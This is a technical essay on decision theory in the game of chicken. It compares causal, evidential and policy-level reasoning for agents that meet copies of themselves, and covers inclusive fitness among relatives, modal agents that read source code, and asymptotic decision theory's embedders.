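The proof resembles Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium. It assigns to each mixture x the set of mixtures that score best if we suppose the agent has chosen x. The assumptions ensure that the scores vary continuously and that if two mixtures tie for best, any blend of them is also best. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one mixture belongs to its own set, which makes that mixture ratifiable.

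Drivers with independent coins meet both assumptions. A driver certain to go straight expects its copy to go straight with probability 1, one certain to swerve expects probability 0, and one that goes straight with probability p expects p, the weighted average. With a shared coin, the cost assumption fails even if flipping is free. When the copy goes straight, so does the driver, so the coin can't give the driver the outcome of swerving. This is why the theorem doesn't rescue the mixture in Plommer's cases.

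To show how the evidence assumption can fail, Halpern describes a predictor who puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, he thinks the agent won't choose. If randomizing gives the agent no evidence about where the money is, an even mixture is ratifiable. But if the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever he foresees any randomizing, an agent that randomizes would rather take the red box for certain. An agent that chooses either box for certain should expect the money to be in the other one, so no choice is ratifiable.

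In a case from Joyce, randomizing instead removes evidence. You are thinking of shooting a king, and you may have a brain lesion that makes people more likely to shoot and certain to miss. Killing him is worth 10, missing −10 and refraining 0. You think you have the lesion with probability 0.75 if you shoot and 0.125 if you refrain, so choosing either option makes the other look better. But if you randomize with a coin unrelated to the lesion, the probability stays at its initial 0.3. Shooting is then worth 4, and a mixture that shoots with probability p is worth 4p. You would prefer to shoot for certain, so again no mixture is ratifiable.

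### Fees and penalties

Richter had already shown in the 1980s that ratifiable acts may not exist if randomizing is penalized. Paul Weirich added such a penalty to Death in Damascus. If the man randomizes, Death will know and will find him wherever he is. Halpern gives a milder example, rock–paper–scissors with a small fee for randomizing. A player who randomizes could save the fee by choosing a single best reply to the opponent's probabilities, so neither player randomizes in equilibrium. But if neither randomizes, at least one of them can do better by switching to another move, so the game has no equilibrium, however small the fee.

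In the running example, any fee for randomizing makes the Nash mixture unratifiable, because the driver could get 0.8 from either action without paying. But an agent that uses evidential reasoning to evaluate whole policies gains 0.01 from randomizing, so it will still flip its coin if the fee is less than 0.01. In Richter's button case, it would pay up to 6.8 euros to randomize.

Harper regarded problems with no ratifiable act as pathological and didn't mind if causal decision theory gave no advice about them. Halpern replies that a penalty for randomizing isn't pathological, since randomizing takes mental effort. He doesn't think agents must always choose ratifiable acts, and agrees with Joyce that some regret afterwards doesn't make a choice wrong.

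Schwarz objects to the silence for a different reason. He wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and these should cover as many cases as possible. In his version of the Damascus story, Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister will strike you down if you finish deliberating unsure what you will do. Schwarz suggests you should settle on one of the cities, even though neither choice is ratifiable.

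### Agents that value choosing

Pitis considers the opposite of a fee, a bonus for keeping several actions open. Pitis separates chance, which the environment imposes on an agent, from choice, which is the agent's selection among its options, and applies the Independence axiom only to chance. An agent may then value a choice between actions more than a lottery that gives the same actions with the same probabilities.

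Pitis adds axioms for choice. One is that the relative probability of two actions shouldn't depend on what else is available. With three or more actions, the full set of axioms leads to softmax, a rule common in machine learning that makes an action's probability proportional to exp(β × score), where β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. So an agent can have a consistent preference for randomizing that doesn't depend on other players.

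However, this preference doesn't give copies the right probability. One of the axioms requires actions with higher scores to have higher probabilities. If both drivers go straight with probability 0.1 and score actions causally, going straight scores higher, so the axiom requires them to go straight more than half the time. Chicken has only two actions, so the axioms don't single out softmax, but drivers could still use it. If they do, and they predict each other correctly, they settle on a probability of going straight between 0.2 and 0.5. With β = 10, this probability is about 0.29 and their average payoff is about 0.774, excluding any bonus. Swerving would always give them a higher payoff than that.

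### An agent that knows its own policy

Demski argues that causal and evidential evaluation agree if an agent knows its own mixed strategy. They differ only when an action is evidence about something it doesn't cause. Demski represents the agent's situation as a network of causes and effects, with one node for the probabilities it chooses and another for its action. The argument needs four assumptions:

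- The agent knows which probabilities it has chosen.
- Nothing else influences its action, and anything correlated with the result of its coin is an effect of that result.
- Every action has at least a tiny probability, so the agent can always ask what to expect if it takes that action.
- Apart from these tiny probabilities, the agent takes only actions with the highest score.

Once the agent knows the probabilities it has chosen for its actions, the action it takes gives it no further evidence about what led it to choose those probabilities. Each action's evidential score then equals its causal score, so evidential and causal agents accept the same mixed strategies.

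Copies with independent coins can satisfy all four assumptions. A driver that knows it has settled on going straight with probability 0.1 knows its copy has too, and going straight tells it nothing more about the copy. Both evaluations give going straight 0.9 and swerving 0.8, so neither agent can keep to 0.1. The only stable probability is 0.2. By the same reasoning, Demski's evidential agent defects against a copy in the prisoner's dilemma if the copy has its own coin.

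With a shared coin, the assumption about influences fails, because the copy's action is correlated with the driver's coin but isn't an effect of it. Evidential evaluation then gives going straight a score of 0, so swerving is better, whatever the driver knows about its policy. Causal evaluation still gives both actions a score of 0.8 when the probability is 0.2. To make the two evaluations agree again, Demski suggests requiring an agent to treat anything that remains correlated with its action as an effect of it. A causal driver would then count the copy's crash as a consequence of its own decision, and would swerve. Demski admits this proposal is far from watertight, and became less optimistic about the general approach after finding a puzzle, XOR Blackmail, that it couldn't represent.

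For copies with independent coins, the most important assumption is that the agent already knows its policy. To compare a probability of 0.1 with 0 and 0.2, a driver has to treat each as something it might choose. Demski acknowledges that the argument would fail for an agent that scored whole probability distributions this way, but replies that an agent that is certain of its policy can't ask what to expect if it chose a different one.

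The same driver can use both kinds of evaluation at different times. Before it has chosen a policy, it can score the probabilities evidentially, pick 0.1 and expect 0.81. If it then scores the two actions again, knowing that it and its copy have picked 0.1, it will go straight, and so will its copy. To get the 0.81, it has to choose its policy once and then let the coin determine the action. Demski also thinks that such problems call for methods such as updateless reasoning, rather than a better way of scoring single actions.

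## Which procedure does best when the opponent is not always a copy?

A driver that chooses a probability of 0.1 and obeys its coin averages 0.81 against a copy with its own coin. But it may also meet drivers that run other procedures. The table shows what four policies average against five kinds of opponent in the running example. The last opponent, the responder, can read the driver's policy but can't foresee how the driver's coin will land. It takes whichever action has the higher expected payoff for itself given that policy.

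| Policy | Copy, independent coins | Copy, shared coin | Never swerves | Always swerves | Responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always go straight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight with probability 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Straight with probability 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.64 to 0.84 |

No policy is best against every opponent. Going straight with probability 0.1 is best only against a copy with independent coins. Always swerving is best against a copy with a shared coin and against a driver that never swerves, and always going straight is best against the other two opponents. Going straight with the Nash probability of 0.2 isn't best against any of them.

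A responder goes straight if the other driver goes straight less than 20% of the time. Against the 0.1 mixture it always goes straight, so they crash one time in ten. At exactly 0.2 the responder is indifferent, so the driver's payoff depends on how the responder breaks the tie. A responder that could also foresee the result of the coin flip would be easier to play against, because it would swerve exactly when the driver was about to go straight. The 0.1 mixture would then never crash and would average 0.82.

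Always swerving guarantees 0.8. The 0.1 mixture scores 0.01 more than that against a copy with independent coins, but 0.08 less against a copy with a shared coin, a driver that never swerves or a responder. If those are the only possible opponents, the mixture is better only when the combined probability of the last three is below 1/9.

A driver that could recognise its opponent would use the best policy in each column. The best choice is less clear when the driver can't tell a copy from a stranger.

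### A copy with probability r

Suppose the opponent is a copy with probability r and otherwise a random member of the population. All coins are independent. If a driver goes straight with probability x and the rest of the population does so with probability y, the driver expects:

W(x, y) = r(0.8 + 0.2x − x²) + (1 − r)(0.8 + 0.2x − xy)

When x rises slightly, W changes at a rate of 0.2 − 2rx − (1 − r)y. The population is stable if a driver can't do better than to use the same probability as everyone else. To find that probability, set x and y equal to p and the rate equal to zero:

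0.2 − (1 + r)p = 0, so p = 0.2 / (1 + r)

This probability of going straight is the Nash probability, 0.2, at r = 0. It falls as copies become more common and reaches the best common probability, 0.1, at r = 1. A driver that raises its chance of going straight does so in every game, but its opponent makes the same change only when that opponent is a copy.

A driver that uses probability x when everyone else uses the stable probability p loses r(x − p)² compared with using p. It therefore strictly prefers p if it has any chance of meeting a copy. At r = 0, it is indifferent between all probabilities, as it always is in the Nash mixture.

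The stable probability differs from the one that would make everyone best off if they all used it, which is 0.1 whatever r is. For example, suppose r is 1/2 and everyone uses 0.1. A newcomer that uses 0.15 averages 0.81125, while the others average 0.81. If more successful procedures spread, the population moves to 0.133, where everyone averages about 0.809.

For other payoffs, the stable probability is:

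p = [(T − R) − r(R − S)] / [(1 + r)(S + T − R − P)]

If the result is negative, the stable policy is always to swerve. In Aumann's version of chicken, with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0, this happens when r exceeds 1/4. A driver who swerves alone loses so much in this version that even a modest chance of meeting a copy rules out going straight.

These formulas assume that the strangers adapt too. If they instead go straight with a fixed probability q, the driver's best probability of going straight in the running example is (0.2 − (1 − r)q) / (2r), or the nearest possible value if that is below 0 or above 1. If the strangers use the Nash probability, every policy earns 0.8 against them, so only the meetings with copies affect the choice, and the best probability is 0.1 however rare copies are. If the strangers always swerve, the driver should go straight with probability 0.1/r, or every time if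 r is 0.1 or less. If they never swerve, the driver should always swerve unless r is above 0.8.

### Hawk–dove between relatives

Biologists met this problem in contests between relatives, which may carry the same gene for how to fight. In 1964, William Hamilton proposed that animals evolve to act as if they were maximising their "inclusive fitness", which is an animal's own survival plus its effects on its relatives' survival. The effect on each relative is weighted by the probability that the animal and that relative share a gene through a common ancestor, which is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins.

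As Bergstrom (2000) explains in *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*, Hamilton studied cases in which costs and benefits add up, so a relative's action affects an animal the same way whatever that animal does. Hawk–dove is different because a relative that fights does the most harm to an animal that is also fighting. John Maynard Smith conjectured that inclusive fitness would still predict the outcome of such games. In 1979, Alan Grafen used hawk–dove to show that it doesn't always.

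Grafen's objection was that an animal is more likely to meet its own strategy than it would be if it met the population at random. We can see the effect in the running example if each animal is either a hawk for life, which always goes straight, or a dove, which always swerves. Let h be the share of hawks. A hawk meets another hawk with probability r + (1 − r)h, so it averages (1 − r)(1 − h). A dove always gets 0.8. The two do equally well when:

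h = (0.2 − r) / (1 − r)

When r is 0.1, hawks make up 11% of the population, and when r is 0.2 or more there are none. If we instead score each type by its own payoff plus r times its relative's, the two types tie at h = 0.2/(1 + r), or 18% when r is 0.1. This is wrong for lifelong hawks and doves, but it is the stable probability of playing hawk for animals that can mix the two strategies. Grafen wrote that in the mixed case the inclusive fitness approach "amazingly happens to give the correct answer".

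| Probability r that the opponent is a copy | Stable probability if all can mix | Average payoff | Stable share of hawks if none can mix | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 1/8 | 0.178 | 0.804 | 8.6% | 0.8 |
| 1/4 | 0.160 | 0.806 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1/2 | 0.133 | 0.809 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.810 | 0 | 0.8 |

The population that can't mix averages 0.8 at every r, because its doves always get 0.8 and its hawks do no better. The population that can mix gets most of the available gain even at moderate values of r. If copies share a coin, the stable probability of going straight is (0.2 − r)/(1 − r), the same as the share of lifelong hawks, because in both cases two copies that meet always do the same thing.

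W. G. S. Hines and Maynard Smith accepted Grafen's argument in a 1979 paper. They modelled relatives that reproduce asexually and play any symmetric two-player game, and they called W = r × (payoff against one's own strategy) + (1 − r) × (payoff against the population's strategy) "personal fitness". They proved that if animals can mix freely, any equilibrium under personal fitness that uses every action is also an equilibrium under inclusive fitness. The converse is not always true. In the matching game, mixing at even odds is an equilibrium under inclusive fitness but not under personal fitness, because a mutant that always takes the first action matches every relative that shares its gene, so it averages (1 + r)/2 while the others average 1/2.

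Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, explain why mixing matters. Suppose a mutant goes straight slightly more often than the rest, by an amount d. Inclusive fitness leaves out the crashes in which the mutant and a relative with the same mutation both went straight because of it. These happen with probability d², which is negligible when d is small. For a mutant that always goes straight in a population that never does, d is 1, and the omitted crashes determine the result. Levin and Grafen were defending inclusive fitness against recent models in which animals don't maximise it, and they argue that those models used the wrong formula for it and left out mixed strategies. Their defence works for animals that can mix, but not for procedures that always output a single action.

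Bergstrom asked whether the result also holds for species with two parents. A rare mutant gene almost always comes from only one of them, so a full sibling of a carrier has the gene with probability 1/2. Assuming that a single copy of the gene is enough to change behaviour, he proved that a strategy that everyone uses can resist such mutants only if no other strategy has a higher personal fitness against it. For full siblings in the running example, only a probability of 0.133 meets this condition. Bergstrom calls the rule "semi-Kantian" because an animal following it acts as if its relative will do the same thing with probability r. At r = 1, the rule becomes Roemer's question of which action one would most like everyone to take.

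Siblings also have labels, because one is older. Bergstrom found that the outcome then depends on how genes control behaviour in the two roles. Personal fitness gives the right answer if one gene sets behaviour in both roles, while inclusive fitness does if each role has its own, unlinked gene. Suppose all siblings in the running example use the stable mixture regardless of age. A mutation in a single gene for both roles could make its carriers bolder by d when older and more cautious by d when younger, which gains them rd² on average. If the roles have separate genes, a mutation in one of them changes behaviour in only one role and gains nothing. Wei Dai's two theories differ in a similar way, since the copies reliably made use of their numbers only when a single calculation chose the outputs for both.

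Personal fitness is an evidential quantity, because it depends on what an animal's strategy implies about its opponent's. Skyrms (2002) makes this connection in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, arguing that Richard Jeffrey's decision theory is the right way to calculate expected fitness when animals meet others like themselves. *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* compares inclusive fitness to causal decision theory and argues that only inclusive fitness properly separates the causes at work.

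In chicken, a selfish driver that evaluates whole policies evidentially has the same stable probability, 0.2/(1 + r), as a driver that uses causal evaluation but cares about its opponent's payoff r times as much as its own. The selfish driver strictly prefers this probability to any other, but the second driver is indifferent between all probabilities once everyone uses it.

### Preferences that survive

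Evolution could also act on people's preferences and leave them to choose their own actions. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, model a large population in which people meet in pairs to play a symmetric game. Each person chooses the action that best satisfies their own preferences, but the game's payoffs determine which preferences spread. Nobody knows the preferences of the person they meet, but everyone acts as if they knew how common each kind of preferences was.

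Matching can be assortative, meaning that people with the same preferences are more likely to meet. Alger and Weibull measure this as the probability that a person with a rare preference meets someone who shares it, minus the probability that a person with the common preference meets someone with the rare one. Their index, which plays the same role as r, runs from 0, when people meet at random, to 1, when each type meets only itself.

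They call a person *homo moralis* if they maximise:

(1 − κ) × (payoff against what the other does) + κ × (payoff if both did what I do)

The number κ is the person's degree of morality. At κ = 0, the person is the selfish *homo economicus* of textbooks, and at κ = 1, they choose the action that would be best if everybody took it.

Alger and Weibull prove that *homo moralis* with κ equal to the index of assortativity resists every rare type that would behave differently, provided that it always has a single best choice against its own kind. They also prove that, if the range of possible preferences is wide enough, any type with only one way of behaving is vulnerable whenever this *homo moralis* wouldn't behave that way. So selfish preferences can survive when people meet at random or when each person's payoff doesn't depend on the other's choice, but they generally fail when people tend to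 meet their own type and their payoffs do depend on each other's choices.

Their formula for games with two actions gives 0.2/(1 + κ) in the running example. They remark that *homo moralis* with a positive κ violates the usual axioms of expected utility, which is why such a person can strictly prefer randomizing to either action in chicken.

Alger and Weibull's index differs from market share. Suppose one company's procedure runs half the cars on the road and cars meet at random. A single car with a new procedure is no more likely than any other to meet one like itself, so the index is 0 and the stable probability is 0.2. But the company can change all its cars at once, so it should count half of their opponents as copies. If a rival company owns the other half and reasons the same way, both settle on 0.2/(1 + ½), or 0.133. With ten equal companies, each settles on 0.182. As the number of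 companies grows, the probability approaches 0.2, which separate selfish drivers would use.

### Programs that read each other

The people in Alger and Weibull's model can't see each other's preferences. Programs that can read each other's source code might be able to do more. Arbital's *Modal combat* describes a way to study this, using programs that may read each other but not run each other, since two programs that each waited for a simulation of the other would never finish. Each program instead searches for proofs about how its opponent will act.

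Researchers developed these "modal agents" for the prisoner's dilemma. A blog post, *Modal Chicken*, tries to adapt them to chicken. The goal is a program that swerves against itself and otherwise swerves only when its opponent doesn't. The post begins with two fixed drivers, SwerveBot, which always swerves, and NerveBot, which never does. It then defines CarefulBot, which swerves only if it can prove that its opponent will go straight, and offers a proof that CarefulBot swerves against itself.

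Commenters on *Modal Chicken* found a mistake in the proof, which assumes that if the program swerves, there must be a proof that it does. If the proof system proves only truths, the program goes straight against itself and the two copies crash. The program swerves only if it proves that its opponent goes straight, but if it swerved against a copy, the copy would swerve too, and the proof would be false. One commenter suggested renaming the program BoldBot and giving the name CarefulBot to a program that swerves unless it can prove that its opponent swerves. By the same argument, this new CarefulBot swerves against itself, because going straight would require a false proof that its copy swerves.

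| Program | Payoff against itself | Against SwerveBot | Against NerveBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwerveBot | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| NerveBot | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| BoldBot (the original CarefulBot) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| CarefulBot (as repaired) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

BoldBot and the repaired CarefulBot both respond perfectly to the two fixed drivers. They differ only in what they do when they can't prove anything useful, as happens when they meet a copy. The post also describes a more elaborate program, AstuteBot, that is supposed to swerve against itself and NerveBot and go straight against SwerveBot and the original CarefulBot. The author was unsure of these results, and a commenter pointed out that the written explanation of AstuteBot was inconsistent, so the results are best treated as unproved.

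The repaired CarefulBot beats BoldBot, though one might expect the reverse. Suppose there is a proof that CarefulBot goes straight and BoldBot swerves. That proof would lead each program to act that way, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and CarefulBot gets 1 while BoldBot gets 0.8.

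Another comment is about cautious programs that use proof systems of different strengths, where each stronger system adds the assumption that the weaker one is consistent. The commenter argued that the program with the stronger system goes straight and the other swerves, but began to doubt this after noticing that the reverse would then be true of bold programs. Both results are correct, because exchanging "swerve" and "go straight" turns a cautious program into a bold one and so reverses which program swerves. The difference in proof strength distinguishes the programs, so two nearly identical programs can reach the 0.9 average that exact copies miss.

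Modal agents of this kind are deterministic, so none of them can get the 0.81 that copies can get by flipping independent coins. Determinism also matters in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that for any finite set of modal agents in this game, another modal agent beats all of them. Even players who choose their programs at random can't reach an equilibrium, though they can if the programs themselves may randomize.

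The same post proves that players who submit programs can achieve any pattern of joint behaviour, even if they choose the programs separately. The first player picks a program at random from a set in which each program encodes a full plan, and the other players' programs read their parts from it. In chicken, this would let one driver go straight while the other swerves, with each driver equally likely to be the one who goes straight, for an average payoff of 0.9. But one player has to act as the first player, and two exact copies would both try to write the plan or both try to read it.

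### Committing to go straight

The simplest way to exploit an opponent that reads one's program is to be NerveBot. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says that chicken seems to favour irrational agents. If you know that Bob is insane and will go straight no matter what, you have to swerve, and Bob wins. The book mentions rumours that during the Cold War the CIA leaked false reports that the US president was an alcoholic, and that the KGB falsified medical reports to suggest that Brezhnev was senile. Each side hoped to seem willing to retaliate against a nuclear strike even with nothing left to gain.

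Commitment works against responders because they base their own policy on the other driver's. NerveBot gets 1 and the responder gets 0.8, which is the most it can get once NerveBot has committed. When NerveBot plays a copy of itself, both follow the same procedure, so neither gives way and both get 0.

A driver doesn't need to commit itself completely to make a responder swerve, since any probability of going straight above 0.2 is enough. At just over 0.2, it averages about 0.84 against a responder and almost 0.80 against a copy with an independent coin. Suppose a fraction s of its opponents are responders and the rest are such copies:

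- If s is below about 9%, the driver should accept that responders will go straight, and use a probability of 0.1 or less.
- If s is between 9% and 50%, it should go straight just over 20% of the time.
- If s is between 50% and 90%, it should go straight with probability 0.1/(1 − s).
- If s is 90% or more, it should always go straight.

When three quarters of opponents are responders, for instance, the driver does best by going straight 40% of the time, which earns 0.84 on average. Always going straight would earn 0.75. The calculation depends on responders reading the policy correctly and on the driver knowing how they will respond.

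Commitment also becomes less useful as it spreads. Suppose a few drivers with a visible commitment to go straight join a population of responders who average 0.8 when they meet each other. If opponents meet at random, a committed driver averages 1 minus the share of committed drivers, so commitment spreads until 20% of drivers have it. If a committed driver has an extra chance r of meeting another, the share stops at (0.2 − r)/(1 − r), as it did for lifelong hawks, and commitment can't spread at all once r reaches 0.2. Alger and Weibull leave this out by assuming that preferences are private. They note that when people know each other's preferences, evolution usually favours something other than plain self-interest, even with random matching.

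A program that can read its opponent's text might go straight with probability 0.1 if that text is identical to its own, and always go straight otherwise. It would get 0.81 against a copy and 1 against a responder. But if a second programmer wrote the same idea in a different programming language, the texts would differ, so both programs would go straight and crash. A looser test for copies would catch some of these cases, but no program can decide in general whether two texts describe the same behaviour.

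## What goes wrong when the agent must work out which environment it is in?

A driver can know that the other car runs the same program but not know how its own choice bears on what the other car does. It might assume that its copy will make the same choice, or that its copy will behave as usual regardless of what the driver chooses. Experience can't show which assumption is right, because the driver never plays a game in which it changes its policy and its copy doesn't. Yet the two assumptions lead to different choices, just as evidential and causal evaluation do.

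We can write each assumption as an embedder, a model of the environment that takes a policy and returns a payoff. Researchers devised asymptotic decision theory (ADT) in late 2016 for an agent that doesn't know which embedder is right. They set it aside for a time because they believed an ADT agent would crash when playing chicken against a copy of itself.

### How ADT chooses a policy

ADT is partly a response to a problem with learning by experiment. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that can take either 5 or 10. If it believes that taking 10 would turn out badly, it always takes 5 and never discovers its mistake. The obvious remedy is to make the agent try each action at random now and then, but an action taken at random may have a different result from the same action taken deliberately, particularly if someone is trying to predict the agent.

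Suppose an agent gets $1 million multiplied by the probability that a predictor assigns to it choosing option 1, plus $1,000 if it chooses option 2. The predictor has no more computing power than the agent and can't foresee the agent's random experiments, so in every experiment option 2 pays $1,000 more and leaves the prediction unchanged. The agent learns to choose option 2, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent ends up with about $1,000 instead of $1 million.

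An ADT agent feeds different policies to an embedder and compares the payoffs, rather than experimenting. If the embedder models the predictor as foreseeing whichever policy the agent uses, "always choose option 1" returns $1 million and "always choose option 2" returns $1,000, so the agent chooses option 1.

Some of these calculations are too long to finish, or contain the agent itself, so the agent estimates their results using a logical inductor. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced this tool, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and improves them over time. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no simple trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

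The agent has a finite list of policies and a finite list of embedders. On each turn, it goes through three steps:

1. For each embedder, it estimates the payoff of every policy on the list. The policy with the highest estimate is that embedder's recommendation.
2. It feeds its own program to each embedder and compares the estimated payoff with the payoff it expects to get in reality. If the two differ by more than a small tolerance, it drops the embedder. This is the "reality filter".
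3. It picks the remaining embedder whose recommendation has the highest estimated payoff, and follows that recommendation.

The agent then finds out what it actually earned, and the tolerance shrinks towards zero as the turns go by.

The last step is deliberately optimistic. If an embedder overestimates what the agent will earn, the agent follows its recommendation, earns less than expected, and revises its estimate of what it earns in reality. The embedder then fails the filter because it no longer matches that estimate.

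This only works if the list of embedders is finite. Suppose an agent can press a button and has infinitely many embedders. The first predicts that every press gives a reward of 1, the second predicts an electric shock on the first press and a reward of 1 on every later press, the third predicts two shocks before the rewards start, and so on. However many shocks the agent gets, some embedder still predicts a reward for the next press, so the agent keeps pressing. One reader suggested penalising more complicated embedders, as some methods for choosing among infinitely many slot machines do.

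### Three models of the same game

Demski described three embedders for chicken between two ADT drivers in a November 2017 post, which GreaterWrong (2017) lists as "Where does ADT Go Wrong?". All three put the candidate policy in one car, but they differ in which driver they put in the other. The table gives their predictions for the running example, where q is the probability that ADT drivers really go straight when they meet.

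| Embedder | Driver of the other car | Always swerve | Always go straight | Swerve 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The same candidate policy | 0.8 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Spoofer | An ADT driver that thinks it faces the candidate | 0.8 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Delusion | An ADT driver that thinks it faces another ADT driver | 0.8 | 1 − q | 0.82 − 0.1q |

The copy embedder evaluates policies evidentially, and the delusion embedder evaluates them causally. In the spoofer, the second driver adapts to the candidate policy, just as the responder that reads its opponent's policy does. It therefore swerves when the candidate policy is never to swerve.

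Demski didn't choose the name "delusion" and would have called it the real embedder, but he kept the name because he thought it very debatable which model best represents the situation.

If the candidate is ADT itself, all three embedders seem to describe the real game, in which each ADT driver thinks it faces another ADT driver, so all three should pass the reality filter. The spoofer recommends always going straight, with a predicted payoff of 1. This is the highest predicted payoff, so an ADT driver follows the recommendation. Its copy does the same, and they crash.

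Demski compared this mistake to each driver thinking that it moves first and can make the other swerve. He blamed the reality filter, which he thought should test the policy that the agent finally selects. The spoofer may be right about what happens when an ADT driver plays, but it is wrong about what happens when that driver follows its advice.

### Does the spoofer pass the filter?

In September 2018, another researcher argued that Demski uses the name "ADT" for two different programs. The real opponent has three embedders, but the opponent inside the spoofer has only one, in which it faces the candidate policy. Suppose the real drivers settle on always going straight, so each gets 0. An opponent with only one embedder would learn to swerve against such a driver, so the spoofer predicts a payoff of 1. This doesn't match the actual payoff, so the spoofer fails the filter. Under the other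 two embedders, swerving scores better than going straight when the opponent always goes straight, so the drivers begin to swerve, which contradicts the assumption.

This shows that the drivers won't crash forever, but they can't settle on always swerving either. If they always swerved, q would be 0, and the delusion embedder would predict a payoff of 1 for going straight.

A commenter replied that the rebuttal wrongly gave the spoofer the behaviour "always go straight", whereas the filter gives it the ADT program. An opponent that knows it faces the ADT program is in the same position as the real opponent. So if the real drivers crash, the spoofer also predicts a crash and passes the filter. It can still predict a payoff of 1 for a simple program that always goes straight, even though the two programs now behave identically.

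The rebuttal's author answered that the original ADT paper has a continuity condition that excludes such a model. The condition requires an embedder to give almost the same payoff to two programs that come to behave alike. The commenter agreed that this removes the spoofer as they understood it, so whether ADT crashes may depend on whether it considers discontinuous embedders. But the paper's proof that ADT performs well relies on the continuity condition, so the proof can't cover this version of chicken.

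Each side was right about a different spoofer, so neither refuted the other. If embedders respond only to behaviour, the spoofer fails the filter once the drivers keep crashing. If they can respond to code, Demski's argument still holds. Ruling out such embedders by definition is a serious restriction on a theory meant to cover programs, because a program can compare its opponent's text with its own and treat two opponents differently even if they always act alike.

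### How two accurate models lead to crashes

The rebuttal also describes a problem that arises without the spoofer. The driver faces the payoffs of the running example and has three policies: always swerve, always go straight, or use a random number generator in the environment to swerve 90% of the time. It has only the copy and delusion embedders. Both correctly predict the driver's payoff when it gives them its own program, so both pass the filter.

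Suppose the driver predictably uses the copy embedder. It swerves 90% of the time and expects a payoff of 0.81. Its copy does the same, so q is 0.1 and the delusion embedder predicts a payoff of 0.9 for always going straight. That is more than 0.81, so the driver switches to the delusion embedder.

Now suppose the driver predictably uses the delusion embedder. The drivers go straight more often when q, the probability of going straight, is below the Nash probability and less often when it is above, so q tends to 0.2. (The 2018 argument gives 0.8 as the probability of going straight, but the payoffs imply that this is the probability of swerving.) The delusion embedder then predicts a payoff of only 0.8, so the driver switches back to the copy embedder for a payoff of 0.81.

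The driver therefore can't settle on either embedder. If the logical inductor could predict which one the driver would use on a given turn, the same reasoning would make the driver use the other. The choice stays unpredictable only if the two embedders predict almost the same payoff, so the delusion embedder must also predict 0.81. Since it predicts 1 − q for going straight, q must be 0.19.

Let c be the probability that a driver uses the copy embedder. It then goes straight 10% of the time, and with the delusion embedder it always goes straight, so:

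0.1c + (1 − c) = 0.19, which gives c = 0.9

The driver uses the copy embedder 90% of the time and the delusion embedder 10% of the time. These are the embedders' predictions:

| Input | Copy embedder | Delusion embedder |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always go straight | 0 | 0.81 |
| Swerve 90% of the time | 0.81 | 0.801 |
| The ADT driver itself | 0.729 | 0.729 |

The last row is lower than the best prediction in either column because both drivers switch embedders together. They run the same calculation on the same estimates, so they choose the same embedder even though their random number generators are independent. In 90% of games, both use the copy embedder and average 0.81. In the other 10%, both use the delusion embedder, go straight and get 0. Their average across all games is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, less than the 0.8 they would get by always swerving.

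If the drivers switched independently, each would still go straight 19% of the time, but they would crash 3.6% of the time instead of 10.9%. Their average payoff would be about 0.802.

The author was moderately sure that this is the only stable solution but had no proof. Letting the driver choose other probabilities for its random number generator doesn't help. A driver with only the copy embedder would get 0.81 a game. Adding a second model that passes every test of accuracy lowers that by 0.081.

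The delusion embedder is right about everything the filter tests. It correctly predicts that ADT drivers average 0.729 against each other. It also predicts that a driver that always went straight against an ADT driver would average 0.81, which is true of an outsider whose choices were unrelated to the ADT driver's. But when an ADT driver goes straight because of the delusion embedder, its copy always does too.

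### The theorem about argmax

The original paper also contains a false theorem, which says that an agent with one embedder that picks its policy by argmax does at least as well in the long run as every policy on its list. The theorem sounds obvious, since the agent picks the policy with the highest estimated payoff, but the researcher who defended ADT against Demski's argument gave two counterexamples.

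One example is the matching game, which rewards players only for making the same move. The opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent, so always choosing the first move scores 1, as does always choosing the second. But the paper used a softened argmax, which splits probability among policies with almost equal payoffs. Both players therefore choose each move half the time and average only 0.5.

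The proof shows that the best policies all have almost the same payoff, then wrongly assumes that the agent must end up behaving almost exactly like one of them. Two policies with the same payoff can behave completely differently, and a mixture of them can have a much lower payoff than either. An ordinary argmax with a fixed tie-breaking rule would get a payoff of 1 in this game, but the paper softened argmax to make it continuous.

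The other counterexample adapts a problem invented by a poster called drnickbone, who calls it "evil". An agent must take either a plain box or a shiny one. The shiny box itself is worth $10 to the agent. A reliable predictor called Omega works out which box an argmax agent would take and puts $1,000 in the other one. The argmax agent has no random number generator and never gets the $1,000. Agents with other decision theories can work out which box Omega has filled and take it.

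If the game repeats, the argmax agent can't settle on either box. Suppose it takes the shiny box with probability x. The plain box contains the money whenever the agent takes the shiny one, so the plain box looks worth 1,000x. The shiny box looks worth 1,000(1 − x) + 10. The two are equal when:

2,000x = 1,010, which gives x = 0.505

So the agent takes the shiny box 50.5% of the time, and both boxes look worth $505. The original post gives 50.25% and $502.50, which don't fit its stated prizes. The agent actually wins only the shiny box's prize, 50.5% of the time, for an average of $5.05. Always taking the plain box would average $505, because Omega predicts what the argmax agent would do, regardless of who is choosing.

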